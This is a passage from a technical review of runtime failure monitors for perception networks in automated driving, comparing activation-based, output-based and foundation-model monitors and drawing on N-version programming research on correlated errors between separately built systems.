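Advani and colleagues point out a weakness in the planner results. The label compares the planned path with the human's path, and the rival monitor reads the planned path, so it may partly be predicting the label from one of the label's own inputs. For example, if a planner misjudges the speed by 10%, the planned path of a car at 5 m/s is on average 0.9 m from the human's path over the six points, which counts as a success. At 20 m/s the average is 3.5 m, which counts as a failure. A monitor that reads the length of the planned path can therefore predict the failure without assessing whether the plan was sensible.

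As a check, they tried other definitions of failure. Two are narrower comparisons with the human's path. Under one, the planned path fails if it is more than 1 m off to the side after three seconds, and under the other, if it points more than 10 degrees away in the last second. Under two further definitions, the planned path fails if it comes within 1 m of another road user, or if it touches the edge of the road when the human's path did not. These last two depend on the positions of road users and road edges, which come from the dataset's annotations and which neither monitor receives.

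| Failure | Activations | State, command and path | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet, lanes off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 (lane outputs) | 0.811 |
| VAD, path off by more than 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD, more than 1 m to the side | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD, heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD, within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
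| VAD, touches the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The road-edge result is the best answer to the circularity worry. The rival monitor has no information about where the edge is, yet it does better than the activations, and adding the activations doesn't improve it. The answer is only partial, because the label still depends partly on the planned path.

Activations had the best chance of helping in the test for road users, because the network must represent other road users somewhere to avoid them. Both monitors scored about 0.70. Two monitors with equal scores may be catching different failures, and Advani and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that comparing separate monitors can't show whether they complement each other. But they give no score for a combined monitor here, so we don't know how much activations add for this label.

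For heading errors, the AUROC was 0.92, but the driving command alone scored 0.795. These errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well just by recognising turns. Suppose there are 900 straight frames with 9 failures and 100 turning frames with 40. A monitor that only outputs "turning" or "straight" would have an AUROC of about 0.88, but it couldn't distinguish turning frames with failures from those without. When Advani and colleagues looked only at strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to chance.

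The detector studies may have the same problem, with crowded streets instead of turns. If a frame counts as a failure whenever the detector misses any object, a frame with thirty pedestrians is much more likely to fail than a frame with one. A monitor can therefore get a good AUROC by estimating how many objects are in the scene. Neither the Warwick studies nor LFA reports how well the monitor separates failures from successes among frames with a similar number of objects. This would be simple to measure, since the annotations already contain the counts.

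### What defenders of activation monitors can reply

Advani and colleagues are careful about the scope of their result, and several of their limits give defenders something to work with.

The most important caveat is that LaneSegNet's label is calculated only from lanes that the network found and that match a true lane, so a lane it missed entirely doesn't count as a failure, and frames with no match drop out of the test. TRIM and LFA, however, are meant to catch missed objects. A missed pedestrian leaves no box, so the output may contain no sign of him, but the activations may still contain a weak response that fell short of a detection. Outputs could therefore be enough for judging the quality of detected lanes but not for noticing missed objects.

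The probes were also simple. Advani and colleagues compressed the activations heavily before passing them to a small network, and for VAD's planning stage they used only 512 numbers. How a monitor receives the activations can matter a great deal. In the Warwick group's tests of lidar detectors on KITTI, the same last layer gave an AUROC of 0.80 when the monitor received the full grid and 0.60 when it received pooled numbers. A more capable monitor might find something in the activations that the probes did not.

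The tests covered only two networks, both run on recordings, so a plan that touched the road edge never led to an actual correction or crash. The planner test used nuScenes, where a planner that reads only the car's own motion does about as well as far more elaborate ones, as Advani and colleagues point out. On a dataset with harder traffic, the car's state might predict failures less well, and the activations might then add more.

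One earlier comparison seems to favour activation monitors. In their camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues also trained a monitor on simple features of the image and of the detector's output, such as the number, size and confidence of the boxes. Its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.67, well below that of the activation monitors. But in the earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, the reversed box count alone scored 0.87 to 0.89 on KITTI. The labels differed somewhat, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a monitor that had the box count as an input and scored as low as 0.57 was probably badly trained, and Yatbaz and colleagues observe that it put most frames in one class. TRIM's comparison is weaker because its confidence baselines weren't trained on failure labels.

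Those who propose activation monitors now seem to bear the burden of proof. It would not be difficult to train a good monitor on a detector's outputs, including box counts, sizes, confidence and flicker over time, then add the activations and run the paired test on missed objects. Until someone does this, the case for reading object detectors' activations is plausible but not established.

Activation monitors also take less design work, because the same pooling works for any network and an engineer doesn't have to invent 167 descriptions of a lane map. But output monitors are easier to fit to a detector bought from a supplier who won't give access to its internals.

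### What the monitor inherits

An activation monitor has its own weights and labels, but it gets all its information about the road through the network that is failing, which limits the failures it can catch. Suppose a detector's backbone produces almost the same activations for an unlit street with a cyclist and for the same street without one. A monitor that reads those activations can't tell the two apart, just as IVOA's predictor couldn't detect a dirty right lens. It can learn at most that dark streets are risky in general. If the detector misses someone on one dark street in twenty, the monitor can do no better than give every dark street a 5% risk of failure.

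Something like this happened in the camera study. In one KITTI scene, Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist and a pedestrian in poor light, as well as another pedestrian on the street, but the monitor rated the frame as fine. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that misses in dark areas have little effect on their monitor. Darkness was a common cause of the detector's misses and the monitor's failure to flag them.

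A monitor has a better chance of catching an error that arises later in the network. If the activations clearly show a pedestrian, and the detector then deletes the box because it overlaps another one, the information missing from the output is still in the activations. How much of this information a monitor can use therefore depends on which layer it reads. In the lidar study, the encoded scan and the middle layer did better than the last layer. In TRIM, the latest of the three reading points was clearly the weakest, at 0.637 against 0.694 for the best single point. Both results fit the idea that each step of the network discards some evidence of the network's mistakes, but the finer grids in earlier layers are another possible explanation. A monitor that reads the raw image is unaffected by what the network discards, but it has to learn the network's weaknesses from labels alone.

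A monitor that reads a network's outputs has the same independence problem as one that reads its activations, because the outputs are computed from those activations. Advani and colleagues show that outputs are sufficient, which means a monitor can be simpler but doesn't make it more independent. If bright light dazzles VAD's cameras, it affects both the activations and the planned path. The car's speed and steering are measured separately, but on their own they provide little information about what is on the road.

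Unfamiliar places can make a perception network and its monitor worse at the same time, as happened with GA-Net and its predictor. Activation monitors may be especially vulnerable, because an unfamiliar scene changes the detector's performance and also produces activations unlike any in the monitor's training data. Rahman and colleagues' transfers from KITTI to BDD show that the two networks don't always get worse together, but nobody can yet predict when they will.

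Retraining the perception component changes the errors that any failure predictor has to predict, and it can also change what an activation monitor's inputs mean. A channel that responded to wheels may respond to something else in the next version, and a monitor trained on the old version would then misinterpret it.

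## Monitors built from other data and other networks

A monitor that uses only a detector's activations can't recover information the detector has discarded, so some researchers give the monitor information from elsewhere. The usual source is a *foundation model*, a large network trained once on a general collection of images and then reused for many tasks. Other researchers create new failures by degrading good photographs.

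### Comparing a detector with a foundation model

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) try to predict when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, has missed a person. They count an image as a failure if any annotated person in it has no matching detection, and they ignore all other objects. Their monitor draws on outside knowledge from DINO, a foundation model trained on unlabeled images. Both networks stay frozen, and the monitor combines them in four steps.

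1. It takes the detector's activations at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and merges them into one grid of patches.
2. It takes a single vector of 768 numbers from DINO that summarises the whole image.
3. Attention layers, which let each patch draw on other information, refine the patches using first one another and then the DINO vector.
4. Two small networks turn the refined patches and the DINO vector into vectors *a* and *b* of 64 numbers each, and the monitor measures the angle between them.

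The cosine of that angle, *s*, gives the predicted probability of a failure:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)  and  *p* = (1 − *s*) / 2

Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. This pulls the two vectors together on images where the detector found everyone and pushes them apart on the others. The monitor raises an alarm when *s* falls below 0.843, which means the vectors are more than about 32 degrees apart.

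Zimmermann and colleagues chose the angle partly because two random vectors with 64 entries are almost always close to perpendicular. They expect a wide angle, and therefore an alarm, when the input is meaningless or the scene is unfamiliar to either network. But trained networks don't output random vectors, and after step 3 the detector's side already contains information from DINO, so whether unfamiliar scenes set off the alarm has to be tested.

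They trained the monitor on photographs of people from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and tested it on 2,693 others containing 10,777 people. They also tested it on six kinds of unusual image: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. Their main measure is the share of people the detector found in the images the monitor did not flag, with the monitor's threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%.

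| Monitor | What it reads | Trained on failure labels | COCO | Bad weather | Average of six unusual kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | Detector | No | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | Detector | No | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| Simple classifier | DINO | Yes | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Full monitor, without the angle | Both | Yes | 83.7% | not reported | 34.2% |
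| Full monitor | Both | Yes | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs the full monitor performs best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.543 for the best method trained without failure labels. The paper defines an image-level detection rate at the 5% setting but does not report it. For people, however, the table shows that the flagged images contained at least two thirds of those the detector missed. The detector found about 6,930 people in the whole test set and missed about 3,850. Recall on the accepted images was 84.5%, so even if those images contained all 6,930 people found, they contained at most about 1,270 of the people missed.

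The researchers trained the monitor and set its threshold on the detector's own training images. The detector makes fewer mistakes on these images, so the false alarm rate in the test may differ from 5%.

The results are much weaker on unusual images. According to the paper's conclusion, recall is 85% for these too, but the measured average is 34.2%. In the cartoons the monitor accepted, the detector had found only 19.3% of the people, so many unfamiliar scenes full of missed people did not produce a wide angle.

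### How much the outside features add

The table does not include a monitor that uses only the detector and is trained on failure labels. The two detector-only methods it does include were trained only on successful images, so the full monitor's lead over them could come from DINO, the labels or both. A monitor trained on the labels with DINO alone reaches only 69.1%, which suggests that the detector's activations supply much of the useful information.

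The ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, don't settle the question. Without the attention layer that connects the detector's patches to DINO, recall falls by about one point, to 83.4%. But DINO still supplies the other vector in the angle, so this version still uses outside features. Replacing DINO with each of three other foundation models gives between 84.4% and 84.8%, against 85.1% for DINO. The paper gives DINO's result as 84.5% elsewhere, so these differences are too small to rank the models.

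Zimmermann and colleagues say they show that DINO improves on detector features alone, but their results only make this plausible. The paired test that Advani and colleagues used for activations could settle the question. Ideally, both monitors would also take the number of detected people as an input, since crowded images are more likely to contain a miss.

### A second classifier with borrowed knowledge

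*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) checks an image classifier against a second classifier and treats disagreement as a sign that the first may be wrong. The second classifier has the same architecture and trains on the same images, but it also uses text descriptions of each class. The language model GPT-3 generated these as short phrases, such as the shape of a bird's beak or the texture of its feathers, and CLIP, a foundation model trained on images with captions, turned them into vectors. The second classifier learns to place each image near the phrases for its class, which should make it rely on the bird and less on the background.

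Training also gives extra weight to images that the second classifier gets wrong. The weight is 2 times the usual if the first classifier was right and 1.5 times if both were wrong. The 1.5 weight directly discourages shared errors, but only on training images, and the first classifier gets few of those wrong.

One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training images show water birds on water and land birds on land. A classifier that learns to rely on the background then fails on a duck in a forest. At the chosen thresholds, the first classifier's own uncertainty caught 49% of its failures with a 20% false alarm rate, while the second classifier caught 61% with a 14% false alarm rate. The second classifier also detected failures better than disagreement among five copies of the first, trained from different starting points. The results depend on the phrases. Removing five at random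 from each class lowered the correlation between alarms and failures from 0.45 to 0.33.

The second classifier was more accurate than the first on these pictures (82% against 75%), so a developer might use it instead. On most other datasets the two classifiers were about equally accurate, and the alarm still worked.

Subramanyam and colleagues don't report how often both classifiers were wrong on the same image, but their Waterbirds results allow an estimate. Waterbirds has only two classes, so the classifiers always agree when both are wrong. If an alarm means that they disagree, the second classifier was wrong on 39% of the images that the first got wrong and on 14% of those it got right. These figures imply an overall error rate of 20% for the second classifier, close to the reported 18%, so the assumption seems reasonable. The borrowed knowledge improved the monitor, but the classifiers'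 errors were still related, since independent errors would have made the two percentages equal.

More classes hide this problem. On sketches from a dataset with 345 classes, both classifiers were right only about 20% of the time, yet the alarm caught 85% of the failures, because two classifiers guessing among 345 classes rarely make the same wrong guess. The two-class result is more relevant to road safety, because a detector and its monitor agree when both miss a pedestrian.

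Subramanyam and colleagues replaced their second classifier with CLIP itself, which has its own architecture and training data and shares no layers with the first classifier. Surprisingly, the correlation between alarms and failures fell from 0.46 to about zero. They explain that CLIP's features differ too much from the first classifier's for disagreement between the two to be informative.

That explanation is incomplete, since an accurate second opinion would be useful however it was reached. A correlation of zero means that CLIP disagreed with the first classifier about as often when the first classifier was right as when it was wrong. CLIP may have been inaccurate on this task, or the same backgrounds may have misled both. The paper doesn't give CLIP's accuracy, so we can't tell which.

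A monitor that shares too many layers with the component it checks also performs worse, because it inherits more of the component's mistakes. The second classifier takes its input from an early layer of the first instead of from the raw image. In another network, using activations from the first layer gave a correlation of 0.42, and using those from the ninth gave 0.30.

### Measuring familiarity without failure labels

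Novelty detectors need no failure labels, and foundation models can supply their features. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, passed the perception network's training images through a foundation model and modelled the distribution of the features. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm when an image's features are improbable under that distribution. The study compared four foundation models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions) and five ways of modelling the features.

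The simplest takes the cosine between a new image's features and the average of the training features. The most successful, a normalizing flow, learns a reversible function *g* that reshapes the training features *f* into a standard bell-shaped distribution. The log-probability of a new image is then

log *p*(*f*) = log N(*g*(*f*)) + log |det *J*(*f*)|

where N is the bell-shaped density and the last term corrects for how much *g* stretches the space around *f*.

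The familiar images are street scenes from German cities, taken from the Cityscapes dataset. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images flagged at a false alarm rate of 5%. GradNorm, the strongest older method in most columns, uses signals from inside the perception network. The network in the middle column is the same kind as the best foundation model and was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

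| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | ImageNet network with flow | Grounding DINO with flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 57% | 56% | 84% |
| Objects edited into street scenes | 6% | 47% | 98% |
| Dense artificial fog | 94% | 65% | 100% |
| Artificial rain | 100% | 95% | 98% |

The foundation model helps most with unfamiliar objects. It flagged only about 65% of cases with light artificial fog or real rain. It is also the slowest of the encoders tested, processing 16 large images per second on a data-centre graphics processor, although a monitor could skip frames.

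These are detection rates for unfamiliar images, not for failures. Keser and colleagues tested whether familiarity predicts segmentation quality by running networks trained on Cityscapes on driving images from India. Keeping only the quarter of images that looked most familiar raised one network's average overlap with the correct regions from 43.6% to 49.4%. Familiarity therefore predicts quality, but a gain of about six points is small when three quarters of the images are discarded. At the 5% setting, the best monitors flagged practically every Indian image, so a car using one would raise an alarm throughout a drive in India, even where its perception was adequate.

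### Making failures by degrading images

Test drives may contain few failures, but an engineer can make more. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier that reads German speed-limit signs and is right 98% of the time on clean images. They took its 4,110 test images and added haze and blur. The haze formula mixes each pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*:

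*x′* = (1 − ε) *x* + ε *C*

The intensity ε is 0 for a clean image and 1 for solid fog. Five levels each of haze and blur give 25 combinations and 102,750 images. Each combination has one label, based on the classifier's accuracy on its images.

| Classifier's accuracy on the combination | Response | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Normal driving | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limited speed | 7 |
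| Below 40% | Stop or hand over | 3 |

A separate network then learned to predict the response from a single degraded image. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "normal driving".

The labels describe conditions, not individual errors. If the classifier is right on 75% of the images in a combination, it misreads about 1,030 of the 4,110 signs, but all of those images are still labelled "normal driving", so a perfectly accurate monitor would raise no alarm for any of them. The 92% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises haze and blur. The number of misread signs it would miss is unknown.

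The test was also easy. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same sign appear in both. The test used the same 25 combinations as training, with no intermediate levels and no real fog. They describe the study as a demonstration and acknowledge that real weather affects an image unevenly.

The method is useful because it can give a monitor many examples of a common cause such as haze. But engineers must think of each condition before they can simulate it, and they may miss some, such as wet leaves on the lens.

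### What remains shared

All four monitors have their own weights, but each shares a good deal with the component.

| Monitor | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | DINO and its training images | Camera image, detector's activations, COCO training images |
| Subramanyam and colleagues | Knowledge from CLIP and GPT-3, later layers | Camera image, early layers, training images and class labels |
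| Keser and colleagues | Foundation model and most of its training images | Camera image, component's training images |
| Vardal and colleagues | Whole network, artificial haze and blur | Camera image, original sign photographs |

The two monitors trained on failure labels also unavoidably depend on the component for those labels. Sharing the component's input image is harder to justify. DINO receives a smaller version of the image than the detector does, 518 pixels wide instead of 640, so a distant pedestrian who is 20 pixels tall in the detector's input is about 16 pixels tall in DINO's. DINO then summarises the whole scene in one vector, which may well contain no trace of a tiny figure that the detector overlooks.

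A foundation model's training images may also overlap with the component's. DINOv2's training data includes Cityscapes, which many driving networks also learn from. Keser and colleagues argue that this didn't inflate their results, because CLIP and Grounding DINO did better than DINOv2. That reasonably answers the concern about test scores, but not the concern about independence. CLIP's 400 million training images are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them for overlap. A large model's training data also isn't necessarily broad. Zimmermann and colleagues credit models "trained on billions of images", but according to Keser and colleagues, DINO trained only on ImageNet.

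None of the four studies reports which failures the component and the monitor missed together, or why. The closest evidence comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, who measured recall on the images the monitor accepted. Both networks failed on every person missed in those images. The detector alone found 66.1% of people in bad weather, slightly more than the 64.3% it found in ordinary photographs. The monitor raised recall by only 5 points in bad weather, compared with 20 on ordinary photographs, so it helped less in the conditions where a driver would most want a second check.

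## Whether networks trained apart make independent errors

One network can protect against another's mistakes only if the two are rarely wrong on the same input. Software engineers faced this problem with ordinary programs before it came up for neural networks. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), engineers first proposed the method in 1978, and its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems. Language models have since made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with the method again.

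### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two early systems worked much like disagreement monitors. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and switched the lights to red when the results differed. Such systems are safe only if the two programs rarely make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes both systems and tests whether separate development makes shared mistakes rare.

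Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against 15 conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

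Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimate that a million of these would take about twenty years to occur in service.

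Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Pairs of programs varied widely around these averages. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times but never together with any Virginia version. An engineer who picked two of these programs could have got almost any degree of protection, and couldn't have predicted how much from the way the students had worked.

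Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

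The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about the work. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, so a calculation that assumes it may overstate reliability. They said N-version programming could still be useful.

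Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that the same data shows a benefit. When Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and let each group vote, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single versions, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. In an earlier experiment that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a second version masked about 70% of the failures of the first. Separate versions therefore help, but much less than they would if they failed independently.

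### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA explained how separately written programs can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers neither copied from each other nor shared a teacher. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Littlewood and colleagues call this share the difficulty of the input.

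1. A program picked at random fails on *x* with probability *d*(*x*). Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, its failure rate is *p* = mean of *d*.
2. Pick two programs separately. On a given input *x*, whether one fails reveals nothing about the other, so both fail with probability *d*(*x*)².
3. Averaged over inputs, both fail with probability equal to the mean of *d*².
4. The variance of *d* is the mean of *d*² minus the square of the mean, so

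P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(*d*)

The first term is what independence would give. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Otherwise, even programs developed completely separately will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has only five possible inputs.

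| Input | How often it occurs | Share of programs that fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

Each program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. This is because a failure is evidence that the input is hard. Once the first program has failed, the input is probably number 3 or 4, and the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.58% to 64%.

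Adding versions doesn't necessarily help. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a majority vote of three programs from this population would fail on 0.63% of inputs, more often than a single program. Most programs are wrong on inputs 3 and 4, so voting makes the wrong answer more likely there. With many more programs, the failure rate would approach 0.85%, which is how often inputs 3 and 4 together occur.

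The argument applies to neural networks if the population is all the networks that a training procedure might produce. Night scenes, half-hidden cyclists and sun on wet asphalt will probably be hard for nearly all of them. Littlewood and colleagues note that nobody can measure *d*(*x*) for a new software project, because that would take many separately written programs. Measuring it is easier for networks, because a developer could train fifty copies of a small network and count how many misread each labelled test image. The counts would show which test images are hard for this kind of network, but not which unseen images are.

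Debugging may also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to programs that improve through testing, and examines the trade-off between gains in reliability and a possible loss of diversity. A similar trade-off probably arises when engineers retrain a component and its monitor on the same difficult scenes.

### Deliberately different methods

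Eckhardt and Lee assume that all teams work in the same way and differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the developers use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If *d*ₐ(*x*) is the share of programs written by method A that fail on *x*, and *d*ᵦ(*x*) the share for method B, both programs fail on *x* with probability *d*ₐ(*x*) × *d*ᵦ(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives

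P(both fail) = *p*ₐ *p*ᵦ + Cov(*d*ₐ, *d*ᵦ)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If B does well where A does badly, the pair can fail together less often than independent programs would. When both methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

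When components rarely fail, their errors have a negative covariance only if they almost never fail together. Suppose that 1% of frames are dark, another 1% are crowded, and no network fails on the rest. Networks trained by method A fail on 50% of dark frames and 10% of crowded ones. Networks trained by method B fail on 10% of dark frames and 50% of crowded ones. Each network then fails on 0.6% of all frames. Two networks trained by method A fail together on 0.26% of frames, and one of each kind on 0.10%, so using different methods removes more than half of the joint failures. If the errors were independent, a pair would fail together on only 0.0036% of frames. The covariance is positive even though the methods have opposite weaknesses, because neither kind of network fails on the other 98% of frames.

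Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth the effort. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus required it for the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

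### From a correlation to a rate of joint failure

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic of the University of Wuppertal examined how much data it would take to show that automated perception is safer than a human driver. Using German accident statistics, they estimated that a direct test would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, and that labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros. Splitting perception into two subsystems could reduce this to about 52 million frames in their best case, because each subsystem could be tested separately against a much looser target, but only if the subsystems' errors were independent.

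Let *p* be the failure rate of each system and *r* the error correlation between them. The covariance of the two failure indicators is the probability that both fail minus *p*². The correlation is that covariance divided by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of each indicator. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = *r* *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²

The table shows the result when each system fails on one frame in a thousand.

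| Error correlation *r* | Frames per million on which both fail | Share of one system's failures that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 251 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60% |

If two systems each fail once in a thousand cases, a correlation (*r*) of 0.01 between their failures makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the failures were independent, even though most fields would treat a correlation that small as negligible. When failures are rare and both systems fail equally often, *r* is almost exactly the share of one system's failures that the other repeats. For a monitor that flags disagreement between the two systems, that share is the upper limit of the last factor in the missed-failure identity.

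The shortcut doesn't work when the failure rates differ. Knight and Leveson's version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, but those inputs made up only about a third of version 20's failures, so the correlation between their errors works out at only 0.59. Studies should therefore report both the correlation and the share of each system's failures that the other repeated.

The formula also connects to Eckhardt and Lee's result. When two systems come from the same population, *r* equals Var(*d*) divided by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.64 for the task with five inputs.

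### Changing the data, the architecture and the starting weights

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation for small image classifiers. They used two public datasets, taking handwritten letters in 26 classes from EMNIST and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes from CIFAR-10. They trained pairs of networks with the same training images or separate ones, the same architecture or an extra layer in one network, and the same or a different *initialiser*, the rule for drawing the random starting weights. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times. The table shows four of the combinations.

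| What differs between the two networks | EMNIST: correlation | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: correlation | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors, but changing the architecture or initialiser hardly affected it. Statistical tests rejected independence for every combination. The change in architecture was small, an extra layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about architectures that work in very different ways.

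Separate data seems to be the only measure that lowered the correlation between the networks' errors, but it also lowered accuracy. Assuming that the two networks err equally often, the formula uses the correlation and accuracy to give the share of images that both got wrong. On EMNIST, this share is 6.5% whether nothing or everything differs between the networks. On CIFAR-10, it rises from 22% to 26%. The correlation fell because each network made additional errors of its own, while the number of shared errors did not fall.

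A lower error correlation between two networks is an improvement only if they also fail together less often. Suppose both networks misread the same 4 images out of 100 and no others, so the correlation is 1. If both get worse, and each also misreads 10 images that the other gets right, the correlation drops to 0.17, but they still misread the same 4 images. A disagreement monitor would miss as many failures as before, and would also raise 10 false alarms, one for each of the monitoring network's new mistakes.

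The networks trained on separate data were about six points less accurate on CIFAR-10, which is also odd because Gottschalk and colleagues say that they trained every network on half of the data to make the comparison fair. A network's accuracy can't depend on which images its partner learned from, so the networks with separate data probably had fewer images each. If so, some of the fall in correlation came from weaker training, and the benefit of different data alone is smaller than the table suggests.

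They also checked whether the correlation disappears among images of similar difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. To measure how unsure the networks were about each image, they added up the entropy of both networks' output probabilities, then sorted the images into eight equal groups. The correlation was lowest for the images on which the networks were least sure, at 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10 when all three things differed. In the five EMNIST groups on which the networks were most confident, it was 0.9 or higher.

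A correlation near 1 means that the two networks were either both right or both wrong on almost every image in the group. Shared, confident errors are the worst kind for a monitor because neither low confidence nor disagreement would reveal them. Some may be faults in the labels. A single vertical stroke can be an I or an L, so if it is labeled L and both networks confidently answer I, both are counted as wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues don't examine this, so it is unclear how many of the shared errors are real.

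### Training networks not to repeat each other's errors

Since different data and architectures left the errors correlated, Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train the correlation away. They trained two networks together and added a penalty to the usual loss. Whenever one network gets an image wrong, the other pays

−log(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability that it gives to the first network's wrong answer. Suppose the first network reads a Q as an O. If the second gives O a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, and if it gives O a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against ordinary accuracy.

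On EMNIST, a small weight of 7.5 lowered the correlation from about 0.7 to about 0.5. The networks became slightly less accurate individually, but the accuracy of their combined answer rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. With a weight of 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

The small weight mostly affected images on which the networks were unsure. On EMNIST, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least confident of the eight groups but stayed at 0.9 or above in the five most confident. The training therefore did little to reduce the shared errors that a monitor is least likely to notice.

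A committee of five networks gave similar results. When the networks were trained separately, at least one was right on 96% of the EMNIST images, so all five were wrong on about 4%. Each network was wrong about 9% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about six images in a million. The best decorrelated committee reduced the 4% to about 3%. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried a loss that penalised the correlation directly, which drove the correlation below zero but improved the committee even less.

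The penalty may suit disagreement monitors better than these results suggest. It discourages the second network from giving the same wrong answer, while the correlation only measures whether both are wrong. If the second network learns to read the Q as a G, both are still wrong, but their disagreement would set off an alarm. Gottschalk and colleagues don't report how often the two wrong answers matched.

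### Five views of one digit

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors using 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted into three-dimensional point clouds. They rotated each digit by five fixed angles, flattened the results into images, and trained five networks, each on a single angle.

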